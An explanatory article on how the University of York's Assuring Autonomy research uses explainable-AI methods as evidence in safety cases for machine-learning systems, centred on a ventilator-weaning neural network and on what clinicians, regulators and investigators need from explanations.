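# Explainability in AI safety assurance: the research of York's Assuring Autonomy programme

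## Why machine-learning models are hard to assure, and why York turned to explanations

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it gives. It matters for safety because these models are now used to advise doctors and help steer vehicles, where a wrong output can injure someone. The methods engineers have long used to show that a dangerous product is safe enough to use rely on a written description of what it should do and on someone being able to inspect how it does it. A model that has learned its behaviour from data often meets neither condition. Since about 2020, a group at the University of York, in England, has studied whether explanations of a model's predictions can fill part of this gap by serving as evidence that the system around the model is safe.

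### Safety assurance and the safety case

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is safe for its intended use. Much of the work consists of verification and validation. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual engineers' phrasing, in which verification is about building the system right and validation is about building the right system. Suppose a lift's designers require its doors to reopen whenever they meet more than a certain force. An engineer verifies the lift by holding a gauge between the closing doors and checking that they reopen at that force. Validation means checking whether this was the right requirement. A dog's lead caught between the doors offers almost no resistance, so a lift could pass every force test and still move off with the dog and its owner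 on opposite sides of the doors.

Engineers derive safety requirements from hazards, which are situations that put people at risk. They judge each hazard by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If the risk is too high, they add a requirement to make the hazard less likely or its consequences less severe, such as fitting a sensor that detects thin objects in the doorway.

The results go into a safety case, an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control call for one, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which John McDermid, head of the York group, calls "our" notation in the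 Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Staff Spotlight* (2025).

A GSN diagram starts from a claim, or goal, such as "the lift doors do not injure passengers". A strategy says how to divide the claim, perhaps by the different ways doors can injure someone. This gives smaller goals, such as "the doors reopen on a trapped hand", which are divided further until each can be supported directly by a piece of evidence, such as a test report. GSN calls this evidence a solution. Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side, such as the assumption that a technician checks the sensor every month. The notation makes an argument easier to review, but it does not make a bad argument good. Engineers also keep reusable argument patterns, which are diagrams with blanks to fill in for each new system, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

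### No specification, and no view inside

The York researchers identify two obstacles to doing the same for a learned model. One is that it has no written specification. To detect tumours, for example, developers collect labelled scans and train a model to find a pattern that fits them, instead of writing rules for what a tumour looks like. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that this appeals to developers because they can leave the requirements implicit in the data. But accidents are rare, and a data set may hold few examples of the situations that lead to them.

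Writing the requirements down afterwards is hard too. People fill in unstated details as they go, but a machine that takes over a task has to get those details from somewhere. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, a goal that no driver needs spelled out. In medicine, developers often fall back on human performance as the standard to beat. Jia and colleagues point out that this standard is unsteady, because clinicians differ from one another, the same clinician varies over time, and experts may disagree about the best treatment for a patient.

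More testing helps only to a limited extent. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts road signs into 43 classes. Combining those classes with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations to cover, and real roads vary in many more than these three ways.

The other obstacle is opacity. An engineer who finds a fault in ordinary software can trace it to particular lines of code. A neural network, however, consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them can discover almost nothing about what the network has learned from its data. Hawkins and colleagues note that when a test exposes a problem, it is hard to work out how to change the model.

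Either obstacle would be easier to manage alone. Engineers with a good specification could test the model's outputs against it without understanding how the model works, and an expert could judge the logic of a readable model even without a specification. When both are missing, the main evidence left is a score on test data, and a model may score well while getting the right answers for the wrong reasons.

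Jia and colleagues propose that, where explicit requirements are missing, explanations can let people validate the model directly by showing that its predictions rest on valid clinical factors and agree with clinical knowledge. In effect, the doctor's knowledge replaces the specification. This is a reasonable substitute in well-understood parts of medicine, but a weaker one where doctors themselves are unsure or where a model has found a real pattern that no one has described before.

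### Kinds of explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) methods give people an understandable representation of a model or of one of its predictions. Intrinsically interpretable models, such as small decision trees and logistic regressions, hardly need these methods because they are simple enough to read directly. Jia and colleagues caution that even these models can be hard to understand when they have too many inputs or inputs of very different kinds, which is common in healthcare.

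When a model is too complex to read directly, people rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Explanations can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the whole model.

Suppose a neural network that estimates the risk of kidney failure gives one patient a risk of 30%, when the average is 10%. The main post-hoc methods would explain this estimate as follows.

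- **Approximation by a simpler model.** LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, collects the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model has to match the network only for cases close to this patient. Other methods fit one simple model to the whole network, which gives a global explanation.
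- **Feature importance.** These methods score how much each input contributed. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the inputs and the winnings are the 20 points above average, so blood pressure might receive 12 points and age 8. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares the network's internal activity for this patient with its activity for a reference input and traces the difference back to the inputs.
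- **Examples.** A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the patient's record that would have received a different prediction, say the same patient with a better blood test and a low estimated risk. An influential instance is a past patient in the training data who had a strong effect on the trained model or on this prediction.

A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. Jia and colleagues accept that interpretable models give more accurate explanations, and would choose one whenever it performs about as well as an opaque model. Some researchers would allow only interpretable models in safety-critical work.

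### The York programme and its work on interpretability

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a £12 million effort on the safety of robotics and autonomous systems, supported this research. The University of York (2017) announced the effort in November 2017. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a UK charity that supports engineering research and safety, pledged £10 million, and the university pledged £2 million. The programme started in January 2018 under McDermid, funded 26 demonstrator projects around the world, and ended in 2023. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in January 2024.

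McDermid also directs the new Centre for Assuring Autonomy. According to the centre's *Our team* page, he has worked for almost forty years on the safety of computer-controlled systems, including neural networks for Rolls-Royce engine control in the early 2000s. Ibrahim Habli, the centre's research director, works closely with the National Health Service on the safety of AI. Yan Jia has worked on clinical decision support systems, software that gives clinicians a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. The fourth main author, Zoe Porter, joined the programme as a research associate. The medical connections probably explain why a programme about autonomous machines did its most detailed work on explanations in a hospital setting.

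This work begins with a workshop paper by Ward and Habli (2020), *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which extends assurance cases to ethical goals, describes their pattern as a GSN argument for the claim that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in a given context. The first step is to ask why the project needs interpretability. The word "sufficiently" ties the claim to a purpose, since a model could be clear enough for a developer looking for bugs but not for a nurse.

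Rhys Ward also wrote the programme's online guidance, which centres on what to explain, when, and to whom. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one where no accident is acceptable, so people need to predict the model's behaviour in advance. The thing to explain might be a single decision, the logic of the whole model, the learning algorithm, the wider system, or the link between the model's internal parts and concepts people use.

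Explanations serve different purposes before and after a system is deployed. During development, an explanation can expose gaps in the data, guide the choice of model, or help find the cause of a flaw. In operation, it can support a user's everyday decisions, let someone contest an output where the model is known to be weak, or help investigators after an accident. Ward expects developers to need mostly global explanations and end-users local ones.

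The companion page, Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, turns this into a procedure. The project team sets interpretability requirements, decides which types of interpretability would meet them, implements suitable techniques, delivers the explanations in a form that suits the audience, and then evaluates them. In the evaluation, the team checks whether the explanations suit the people who receive them and whether they are faithful to the process they describe. An explanation can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* also quotes a remark from the research literature that experts hardly agree on what interpretability is or how to measure it.

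In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021), McDermid, Jia and colleagues survey XAI methods and match them to the purposes for which different people want explanations. They add that explanations of a model must be accompanied by explanations of the human decisions made in developing it. Jia and colleagues (preprint 2021, revised 2022) examine where XAI methods can supply safety evidence and try them on a model for taking patients off ventilators. A 2023 paper from York covers the explanations that clinicians need.

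### AMLAS and the place of interpretability

York's general method for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Developers follow it as they build a model, and each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of GSN argument. Together these form a safety case for the machine-learning component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that must recognise stop signs.

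| Stage | What the developers must do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Set safety requirements for the component within its system | Detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames once it is within 80 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements on the model | Reach a detection score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove irrelevant German signs from data for a car on UK roads |
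| 4. Model learning | Justify the type of model and the training choices | Choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, and record why |
| 5. Verification | Check the model on data kept from its developers, with formal proof where feasible | Find how much fog pushes the score below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | Show that the requirements still hold in the real system | Repeat the checks after compressing the model for the car's computer |

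The example also shows how hard the specification problem is to solve. The score in stage 2, mean average precision, combines missed signs, false alarms and position errors into one number, although Paterson and colleagues say that a single value can rarely define safe performance. They ask for further justification that the threshold meets the original requirements, and they list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

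Other researchers have used AMLAS. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency-braking system for avoiding pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence generated by the process. Paterson and colleagues also report its use on a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, where deployment revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one case, the system correctly flagged cancer but marked too little of the tissue. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and is not intended for generative AI such as large language models.

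In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues give interpretability a small role, calling it a "soft constraint". They grant that it may be crucial to whether people accept a system, but they count it as a safety requirement only when developers can link it clearly to safety outcomes. Their argument pattern allows such a requirement alongside the compulsory ones on performance and robustness (how well the model copes with inputs that differ somewhat from its training data). They also suggest that decision trees may suit some medical problems better than neural networks, because clinicians can follow the basis for a decision.

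The 2025 journal version gives interpretability a smaller role. It keeps performance and robustness as the minimum requirements but drops the remark that interpretability might be a safety requirement. Stage 4 now lists interpretability, along with reusability, among the practical qualities that developers want from a model. Developers must show that design choices made for such reasons do not compromise the safety requirements. The verification argument relies on testing and formal proof and has no branch for explanations, although the hope in the 2022 paper was to use interpretability as evidence of safety.

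The two positions are compatible. Jia and colleagues present their work as a complement to AMLAS, which in their view sets good objectives without enough detail on how to meet them. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid and his co-authors add that requirements for explainability can also come from a separate York process that deals with whether a system is ethically and socially acceptable. But an ethical requirement does not by itself support a safety claim. Developers who want an explanation to count in the safety case have to argue for that themselves and say which hazard the explanation helps to control.

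## Explanations as evidence in a safety argument: the ventilator case study

York tried out its ideas on the decision to take a patient off a ventilator, which intensive-care doctors make every day. Many of their patients cannot breathe unaided and need a ventilator, which breathes for them through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and studies report such failures at rates of up to 25%. If they leave it in too long, the patient risks pneumonia and injury to the airway. Hospitals follow different protocols, and there is no agreed standard.

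In *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design best known from image recognition, to advise on whether to keep a patient on a ventilator. Every hour, the network takes in 25 facts about the patient, such as age, heart rate, blood oxygen and the ventilator's settings, and gives a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 is advice to continue ventilation for the next hour, while a score below 0.5 indicates that the patient is ready for extubation, the removal of the tube.

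The training data come from MIMIC-III, a freely available database of records from a Boston hospital. The researchers started with 8,860 admissions. They excluded children and patients who died in hospital, which left 7,328, and then records with missing or clearly wrong values, which left 2,685. They then dropped 137 patients who had spent less than eight hours on the ventilator, mostly after routine surgery, and 249 whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. Of the remaining 2,299 admissions, 1,839 went into training, 229 into validation (here, tuning the network's design) and 231 into the final test.

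Because this filtering left no failed extubations among the 231 test admissions, the test score doesn't measure how the network performs on the patients whom early removal is most likely to have harmed. The researchers did not filter out patients whose doctors waited too long, so the network learns that late timing as if it were right.

### Two networks with nearly the same accuracy

McDermid and colleagues compared the CNN with a second deep neural network trained on the same records. The CNN was right 86.5% of the time and the other network 87.1%, so there was no good reason to prefer either on test scores alone.

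The researchers then used DeepLIFT to see which inputs each network relied on. DeepLIFT divides the difference between a network's output and a reference output among the inputs. For example, a small network might add two inputs and cap the total at 1. With both inputs at 0, the reference output is 0. For a patient with both inputs at 1, the sum is 2 and the capped output is 1. Changing either input slightly would not change this output, so a method that only measures the effect of small changes would score both inputs at zero. DeepLIFT instead compares the patient with the reference. The output is 1 higher, and each input contributed half of the increase in the sum, so each scores 0.5.

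The two networks weighted their inputs quite differently. Both relied heavily on how alert the patient was, but the CNN gave more weight to factors a clinician would normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode of operation. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero in the CNN, whereas age and gender mattered more in the other network.

McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the CNN is the fairer of the two, because making a model blind to a protected characteristic rarely removes the risk of bias and can even make it worse. Other inputs may carry the same information, as body weight does because it is correlated with gender. In their view, the scores can still help regulators ask the right questions.

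The choice of reference is another reason for caution. For the ventilator model, York used each input's lowest value in the data as the reference. Jia (2021) points out in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* that an input therefore scores zero for any patient who has its lowest value, although it may matter for other patients. If the data code gender as 0 or 1, everyone coded 0 gets a gender score of zero, whatever the network has learned.

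### The claims in the safety argument

The 2022 paper by Jia and colleagues goes further and builds explanations into a safety argument. It takes its validation objectives from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). One objective is performance, which ordinary test scores measure. Another is analytical validation, which means showing that the software is correctly built, reliable and repeatable. A third is clinical validation, which means showing that the output is clinically meaningful for its intended use. York divides clinical validation into two parts, clinical association and robustness. Clinical association requires evidence for the link between the output and the patient's condition. Robustness requires the model to tell the classes apart without relying too much on any single input.

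The top claim in York's GSN diagram is that the model meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". The argument divides this claim by stage of development.

| Goal | Claim | Support in the 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The data are conformant, complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None; left undeveloped |
| G2 | The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | The CNN outperforms interpretable models (G8) |
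| G3 | Model learning reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions justify the choice of trained model (G15); more evidence needed |
| G4 | Verification and validation show that the requirement is met | G5, G6 and G7 |
| G5 | Analytical validation | None; left undeveloped |
| G6 | Performance | Comparison of test scores |
| G7 | Clinical validation | G9 and G10 |
| G9 | Robustness | Reasons for the method (G11) and counterfactuals for one patient (G12); more evidence needed |
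| G10 | Clinical association | Reasons for the method (G13) and feature importance checked against clinical evidence (G14) |

G1 is undeveloped because the paper does not cover data management in detail. Jia fills the gap in her thesis, where she reports, for example, that all weights are in kilograms, that the team filled missing hourly values from neighbouring hours, and that 40% of the patients are women. But the data are complete largely because the team discarded 63% of the otherwise eligible patients for missing or faulty values. The argument would also need to show that the remaining patients resemble those the model will be used for on a ward.

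G5 is undeveloped for a different reason. Jia and colleagues see no role for XAI in analytical validation because established software engineering already covers it, through formal specifications, test coverage and automatic code checks. This seems right, since an explanation describes how a model arrives at its outputs and would be a roundabout way to find a programming error.

The evidence for the model's performance is weaker than it looks. Performance is measured by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case from one class above a randomly chosen case from the other. The CNN scores 0.923 and the next best model 0.827, which shows that the CNN is better than the alternatives but not that it is good enough. The argument also includes no limit on how early or late a "timely" prediction may be. Without one, nobody can judge whether an error rate of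 one in seven is acceptable.

### Removing the failed extubations

The evidence for G3 concerns the 249 patients with failed extubations. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in some of these cases, and a network trained on them could learn to do the same. To examine this, York trained one CNN without these patients and another with them. The two had nearly the same overall accuracy. The researchers then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly advised continuing ventilation, while the other advised extubation.

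To find out which training examples had led the second network astray, one could delete each example in turn, retrain and compare, but this is impractical for a large data set. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here z is a training example, z_test is the test patient, and θ̂ is the trained network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and ∇L is its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the training loss curves near the trained weights. The result is the rate at which the test patient's loss changes when z counts for slightly more in training.

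In a network with only one weight, these would be ordinary numbers. If the gradient for the test patient is 2, the curvature is 4 and the gradient for the training example is −3, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. This is positive, so counting the training example more heavily would make the test patient's prediction worse.

Three of the 15 most harmful training examples came from patients with failed extubations. Among the most influential examples from that group, more were harmful than helpful. York therefore left the group out and continued with the first network.

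This evidence is modest. Before their removal, these patients made up about a tenth of the admissions (249 of 2,548), so a random 15 would include one or two of them on average. Three is only slightly more, and the other 12 harmful examples came from patients whose extubation had succeeded. The choice of test patient also matters. York examined a case that the second network got wrong and the first got right. The networks differed so little in overall accuracy that there may well be patients for whom the reverse was true, and analysing one of them might have made the failed extubations look helpful.

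There is still a sensible clinical reason to distrust the timing in these records, and Jia and colleagues excluded the same patients from the original model for that reason alone. The influence analysis adds some support to that decision, and would add more if it covered every patient on whom the two networks disagreed.

### Checking the network against a clinical checklist

To assess clinical association, York averaged the DeepLIFT scores over the whole data set and compared the ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. The highest-ranked input was the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale, which is negative for sedated patients, 0 for alert and calm ones, and positive for agitated ones. The first entry on the checklist is that patients be "cooperative and pain free". The next four inputs were the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode, the peak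 pressure during a breath, and the pressure the ventilator maintains at the end of a breath (PEEP). Oxygen and PEEP are also on the checklist. York justifies the other two on clinical grounds, since some modes do not allow a patient to breathe spontaneously and the peak pressure shows how hard the ventilator is working.

Jia and colleagues considered if-then rules as the explanation but preferred rankings. Machine learning is most useful where clinicians have no agreed rules, and clinicians find it easier to agree on which factors matter. Jia and colleagues also cite evidence that a clinician may lack confidence in a rule even when it is 100% accurate on test data.

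This is the best supported of the three uses of XAI, because it draws on the whole data set and on outside medical knowledge. Its weakness is that a model can rely on the right input in the wrong way. York's own *Enhancing the Value of Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Jia, McDermid and Habli, 2021) provides an example. It generates altered versions of one patient's record that would lead the model to advise extubation, and uses DeepLIFT to calculate how much each alteration contributes. In one version the score falls from 0.93 to 0.46. Most of that fall, 0.37, comes from moving the patient from −1 on the Richmond scale to +2, which describes someone agitated enough to fight the ventilator.

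The checklist requires a cooperative patient, and this is the opposite. The network may have learned that a higher value is always better, perhaps because its training data included few agitated patients. One example cannot establish this, but a clinician would want to know about such a fault. The ranking does not reveal it, because alertness comes first whether or not the network has this fault.

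### Counterfactuals and robustness

York's evidence for robustness comes from the same patient. The search for a counterfactual looks for an altered record x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

loss(f(x′), y) + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the network's output for the altered record, f(x′), is far from the desired output y. The second is the distance between the altered record and the original, x. Together they favour altered records that change the network's advice while staying close to the original. York used the program DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which is also designed to produce alternatives that differ from one another. Some facts, such as age and gender, had to stay fixed.

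The patient's original score was 0.93, which is firm advice to continue. The 2022 paper gives three alternatives:

| New score | Inputs changed | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 5 | PEEP, breathing trial, ventilator mode, breathing rate, arterial oxygen |
| 0.17 | 9 | PEEP, breathing trial, ventilator mode, heart rate, oxygen supplied, airway pressure, spontaneous breathing rate, alertness, arterial oxygen |
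| 0.36 | 5 | PEEP, breathing trial, ventilator mode, oxygen saturation, breath volume |

The breathing trial is a test in which the patient breathes with little or no help. Every alternative changes at least five inputs, so Jia and colleagues conclude that the prediction is robust for this patient. In her thesis, Jia adds that counterfactuals can help build confidence that there are no single points of failure, meaning no single input can change the advice by itself.

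The conclusion does not follow. A counterfactual shows that the advice changes at a certain distance from the patient's actual values, but the search may have missed a change at a shorter distance. Five is only the smallest number of changes among the alternatives that DiCE returned.

York's other results suggest that the true number of necessary changes is lower. When Jia restored arterial oxygen to its original value in the alternative with nine changes, the score moved only from 0.168 to 0.169, so that change was unnecessary. In the DeepLIFT analysis of the same patient, one alternative has five changes and a score of 0.27. Ventilator mode accounts for 0.38 of the fall, PEEP for 0.23 and the breathing trial for 0.06. The other two changes contribute almost nothing, so three would probably have been enough.

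A single change might even be enough. In another alternative from that analysis, DeepLIFT attributes a fall of 0.52 to ventilator mode alone. Subtracting this from 0.93 leaves 0.41, which is below the threshold. DeepLIFT's shares need not match the effect of making each change separately, so this isn't proof, but running the network again with only the mode changed would settle the question. If the mode can change the advice by itself, the network relies heavily on a single input, which York's definition of robustness is meant to exclude. The advice might also partly reflect the staff's own judgement, since they choose the mode and may switch it because they already think the patient is improving.

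Counting changed inputs is a questionable measure, because five tiny changes could happen by accident more easily than one large one. Jia and colleagues recommend a distance that accounts for the size of the changes, and they say that a proper robustness score would need many more patients. They also mention formal verification, which could prove mathematically, as no number of counterfactuals can, that no change within a given distance alters the advice.

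### The authors' verdict, and a proposal for the NHS

The York researchers write that their evidence is not enough to justify using the model on patients and that clinical trials will often be needed. There is still no agreed way to compare XAI methods, which makes it harder to justify choosing one over another. Developers must also produce new explanations whenever they update the model. The methods describe what a model does without showing that it is right to do it, so clinicians have to judge that themselves. Whether the descriptions are accurate is a separate problem. The researchers conclude that XAI has a valuable role in safety assurance but cannot assure safety by itself.

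That verdict is fair, although the case study supports its second half better than its first. The explanations were most useful for finding things to investigate, such as the difference between two equally accurate networks, and less convincing as proof that a claim was true.

A more recent paper, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), proposes a framework for Britain's National Health Service that uses explanations in both roles. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products, already require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, but neither defines what evidence about a model's reasoning these should contain. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, would add such evidence to the existing documents at five points: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, risk control and monitoring after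 release.

The worked example is a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP scores show that the model relies too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The team records this as a hazard, retrains the model with more data and uses new explanations to check that it now balances these inputs better. After release, the team watches for changes in which inputs matter most. The example ties the explanation to a named hazard more directly than York's argument does. Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety.

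As of November 2025, the framework had not been tested in any live NHS setting. The sepsis example is a poor substitute for such a test, because a simulation written to illustrate a method cannot show whether the method would catch an unexpected fault. Gigiu plans to build a prototype model next and suggests a pilot in the AI Airlock, a UK programme in which regulators and developers try out medical AI.

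## What different people need from an explanation

The explanations in the ventilator study were meant for the people who build and review safety arguments. A doctor at the bedside has different questions, and so does an investigator who wants to know why a patient was harmed. McDermid and colleagues (2021) ask who might want an explanation, why and when, and use the answers to narrow the choice of XAI method.

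### Who asks, and why

York's researchers distinguish eight groups of people who need explanations. Prediction-recipients, such as hospital patients and mortgage applicants, are affected by a system's predictions but do not use it. End users, such as car drivers, use the system and are affected by the results. Expert users, such as clinicians, use it to make decisions about other people and may have to answer for those decisions. The remaining groups are regulators, accident investigators, lawyers and the courts, insurers, and service providers, the companies that submit a system for approval and vouch for it. The researchers give developers less attention because much other research on explainability already concentrates on them.

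These groups have six purposes between them, and each purpose calls for different kinds of explanation.

| Purpose | What the person wants to do | Suitable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Understand the model or a prediction | Any, depending on the question |
| Compliance | Check the system against law, regulation or good practice | Global before approval; local during use or afterwards |
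| Confidence | Decide how far to rely on the system | Global before deployment; local at the time of a decision |
| Consent and control | Accept advice knowingly, or take back control of a car | Local, at the time |
| Challenge | Contest a prediction | Local, afterwards |
| Continual improvement | Find and correct faults | Both global and local |

McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that clarity is more a condition for the other five purposes than a separate purpose. They based the list on their experience working with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to test whether these groups have these purposes.

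### Approving a system and investigating an accident

The paper then matches groups and purposes to methods. Suppose a company wants to sell the ventilator network to hospitals. The regulator wants confidence that the network complies with the rules for every patient it will be used on, so the regulator needs global explanations before deployment. The paper suggests interpretable models, influential instances and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate alterations that cause a model to make a mistake. The regulator could use these to find out which past patients shaped the network and how small a change in a record can produce wrong advice.

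Suppose doctors follow the network's advice, remove a patient's tube and have to put it back an hour later. The investigator starts with that one patient's record and the network's prediction. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, could estimate how much each input pushed the network towards extubation. A counterfactual could show how the inputs would have had to differ for the network to advise waiting. The investigator also needs to know whether other patients are at risk. For this, the paper suggests global methods such as permutation feature importance, which shuffles one input's values among patients and measures how much worse the model performs.

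The purpose of an explanation therefore narrows the choice of method but does not settle it. McDermid and colleagues call their table illustrative and note that either LIME or DeepLIFT could explain a neural network's prediction after an accident. Some of the table's other suggestions are doubtful. TreeSHAP, which they list for investigators, works only on models built from decision trees. They recommend influential instances and adversarial examples to regulators, yet say elsewhere that both are most useful during training. A regulator would also need the training data to find influential instances, so would probably have to rely on the developer for them.

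Timing also limits the choice. DeepLIFT took a minute or two to produce York's rankings for the ventilator networks, which is fast enough for advice that changes hourly but too slow to help a driver avoid a collision. McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers could use explanations on the road at all. They think it may be justifiable to choose a more powerful model for a car and explain its behaviour after an incident.

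### Describing a decision and justifying it

The 2021 paper's central ethical claim is that XAI methods describe a model's behaviour without justifying it, a limit York also noted in the ventilator study. A model gives weight to an input because doing so produced accurate results in training. Whether that is a good reason depends on decisions people made beforehand, including which data to collect and which errors to tolerate. The developer of a self-driving car, for example, may accept more false alarms about pedestrians to miss fewer pedestrians. XAI can show the consequences of that trade-off, but the developer has to justify it.

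The ventilator network involves a similar choice. The right threshold for its advice depends on how much worse it is to remove a tube too early than too late. That is a matter of clinical and ethical judgement, so no ranking of inputs can show that 0.5 is the right threshold.

Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, illustrate the point with a system that recommends insulin. "The system recommended insulin" is a description, while "the insulin lowered the patient's glucose" is a causal explanation. A normative explanation gives reasons why the treatment was right, for instance that simpler treatments had failed and insulin was likely to save the patient's life. XAI helps people describe a model and trace approximately how its inputs lead to its outputs. Only the people who built the system or chose to use it can give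 the normative explanation, and Porter and colleagues warn that these people may be tempted to "hide behind the data" instead.

Their wider subject is accountability, which they divide into giving an explanation and facing the consequences, and different people may have to do each. After an accident, an employee may have to give evidence in court although only the employer owed the victim a legal duty. The explanation needed also depends on the consequences. Moral blame depends mainly on people's reasons, so engineers who fitted automatic emergency braking for good reasons may not deserve blame if it injures someone in a rare case. Under strict liability, however, a company can owe compensation even if its reasons were good, and the court needs only the facts connecting the company to the harm.

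*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* makes a similar distinction between who is to blame and who must pay compensation, and argues that answering one question does not answer the other. A company could therefore explain its model in great detail while people harmed by the model still have nobody to claim compensation from.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) fits explanations into a larger argument, drawn in GSN. The top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The argument rests on four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding unjustified harm (which includes safety), respecting human autonomy, and distributing the benefits and burdens fairly (justice).

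Transparency, a fifth principle, matters only as far as it helps people act on the other four or check claims about them. Porter and colleagues separate machine transparency, which includes XAI, from assurance transparency, which covers the human decisions behind a system. In their hypothetical example, a fleet of robotaxis repeatedly fails to give way to a human operator in certain places. XAI might show which sensor readings led to the failures, but investigators may also need to know why someone changed the training data.

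A developer can distract people from bad intentions by giving them too much information. Porter and colleagues therefore use the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and say neither too much nor too little. They admit that nobody has yet established how to determine the right amount of information for an assurance argument.

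### What clinicians need, according to York

York's proposal for clinicians is more definite. In *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023) argue that a good explanation helps the clinician accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, so that clinician and system together do better than either would alone. Regulators often regard clinical decision support as low risk because a clinician makes the final decision, so developers tend to test the model alone. Jia and colleagues object that there is little evidence such systems improve clinicians' diagnoses.

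Their proposal draws on research into how experts think. Experts often use little information. Studies found that radiologists rely on two to six cues and pathologists on one to four. Irrelevant information can make their decisions worse, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Experts also group related facts into "chunks". For example, a doctor considering extubation is likely to check whether the patient's acid-base balance is right by looking at several measurements together. A ranking of 25 separate inputs contains too many items and does not group them as a doctor would.

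Jia and colleagues derive four requirements from this research and from Grice's rules. Explanations should contain salient information and arrive in time to be useful. They should come in different types, such as rankings and counterfactuals, so that clinicians can choose one that suits the task. They should be available at different levels of abstraction, from single measurements to broader clinical concepts. They should also be interactive, because clinicians look for different things and may want to ask for more.

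To show what a higher level of abstraction might look like, they regroup the ventilator network's 25 inputs under six headings.

| Heading | Question for the clinician | Some of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Acid-base balance | Is the blood's acidity normal? | pH, carbon dioxide in the blood |
| Oxygenation | Is the patient getting enough oxygen? | Oxygen in the blood, oxygen supplied |
| Ventilation | Can the lungs do the work? | Breath volume, ventilator mode, breathing trial |
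| Haemodynamics | Is the circulation stable? | Heart rate, blood pressure |
| Psychology | Is the patient's mental state suitable? | Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale |
| General information | What else is relevant? | Age, weight |

One suggestion is to add up the importance scores under each heading, as another research group has done for a similar model. This would make the explanation easier to read, but it could hide what a doctor most needs to see. York's example patient has a blood oxygen saturation of 98%, which would look healthy if the ventilator were not supplying pure oxygen. If the saturation contributed 0.2 towards extubation and the oxygen supply 0.2 against it, the total for oxygenation would be zero. Oxygenation would then seem not to matter, even though the network had relied on both inputs.

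Adding up scores also does not show that the network itself combines the measurements as a doctor would. Jia and colleagues' more ambitious plan would avoid this problem by first converting the measurements into judgements such as "acid-base balance is normal" and then training a network to predict from those judgements. The headings would then be part of the calculation instead of labels added afterwards.

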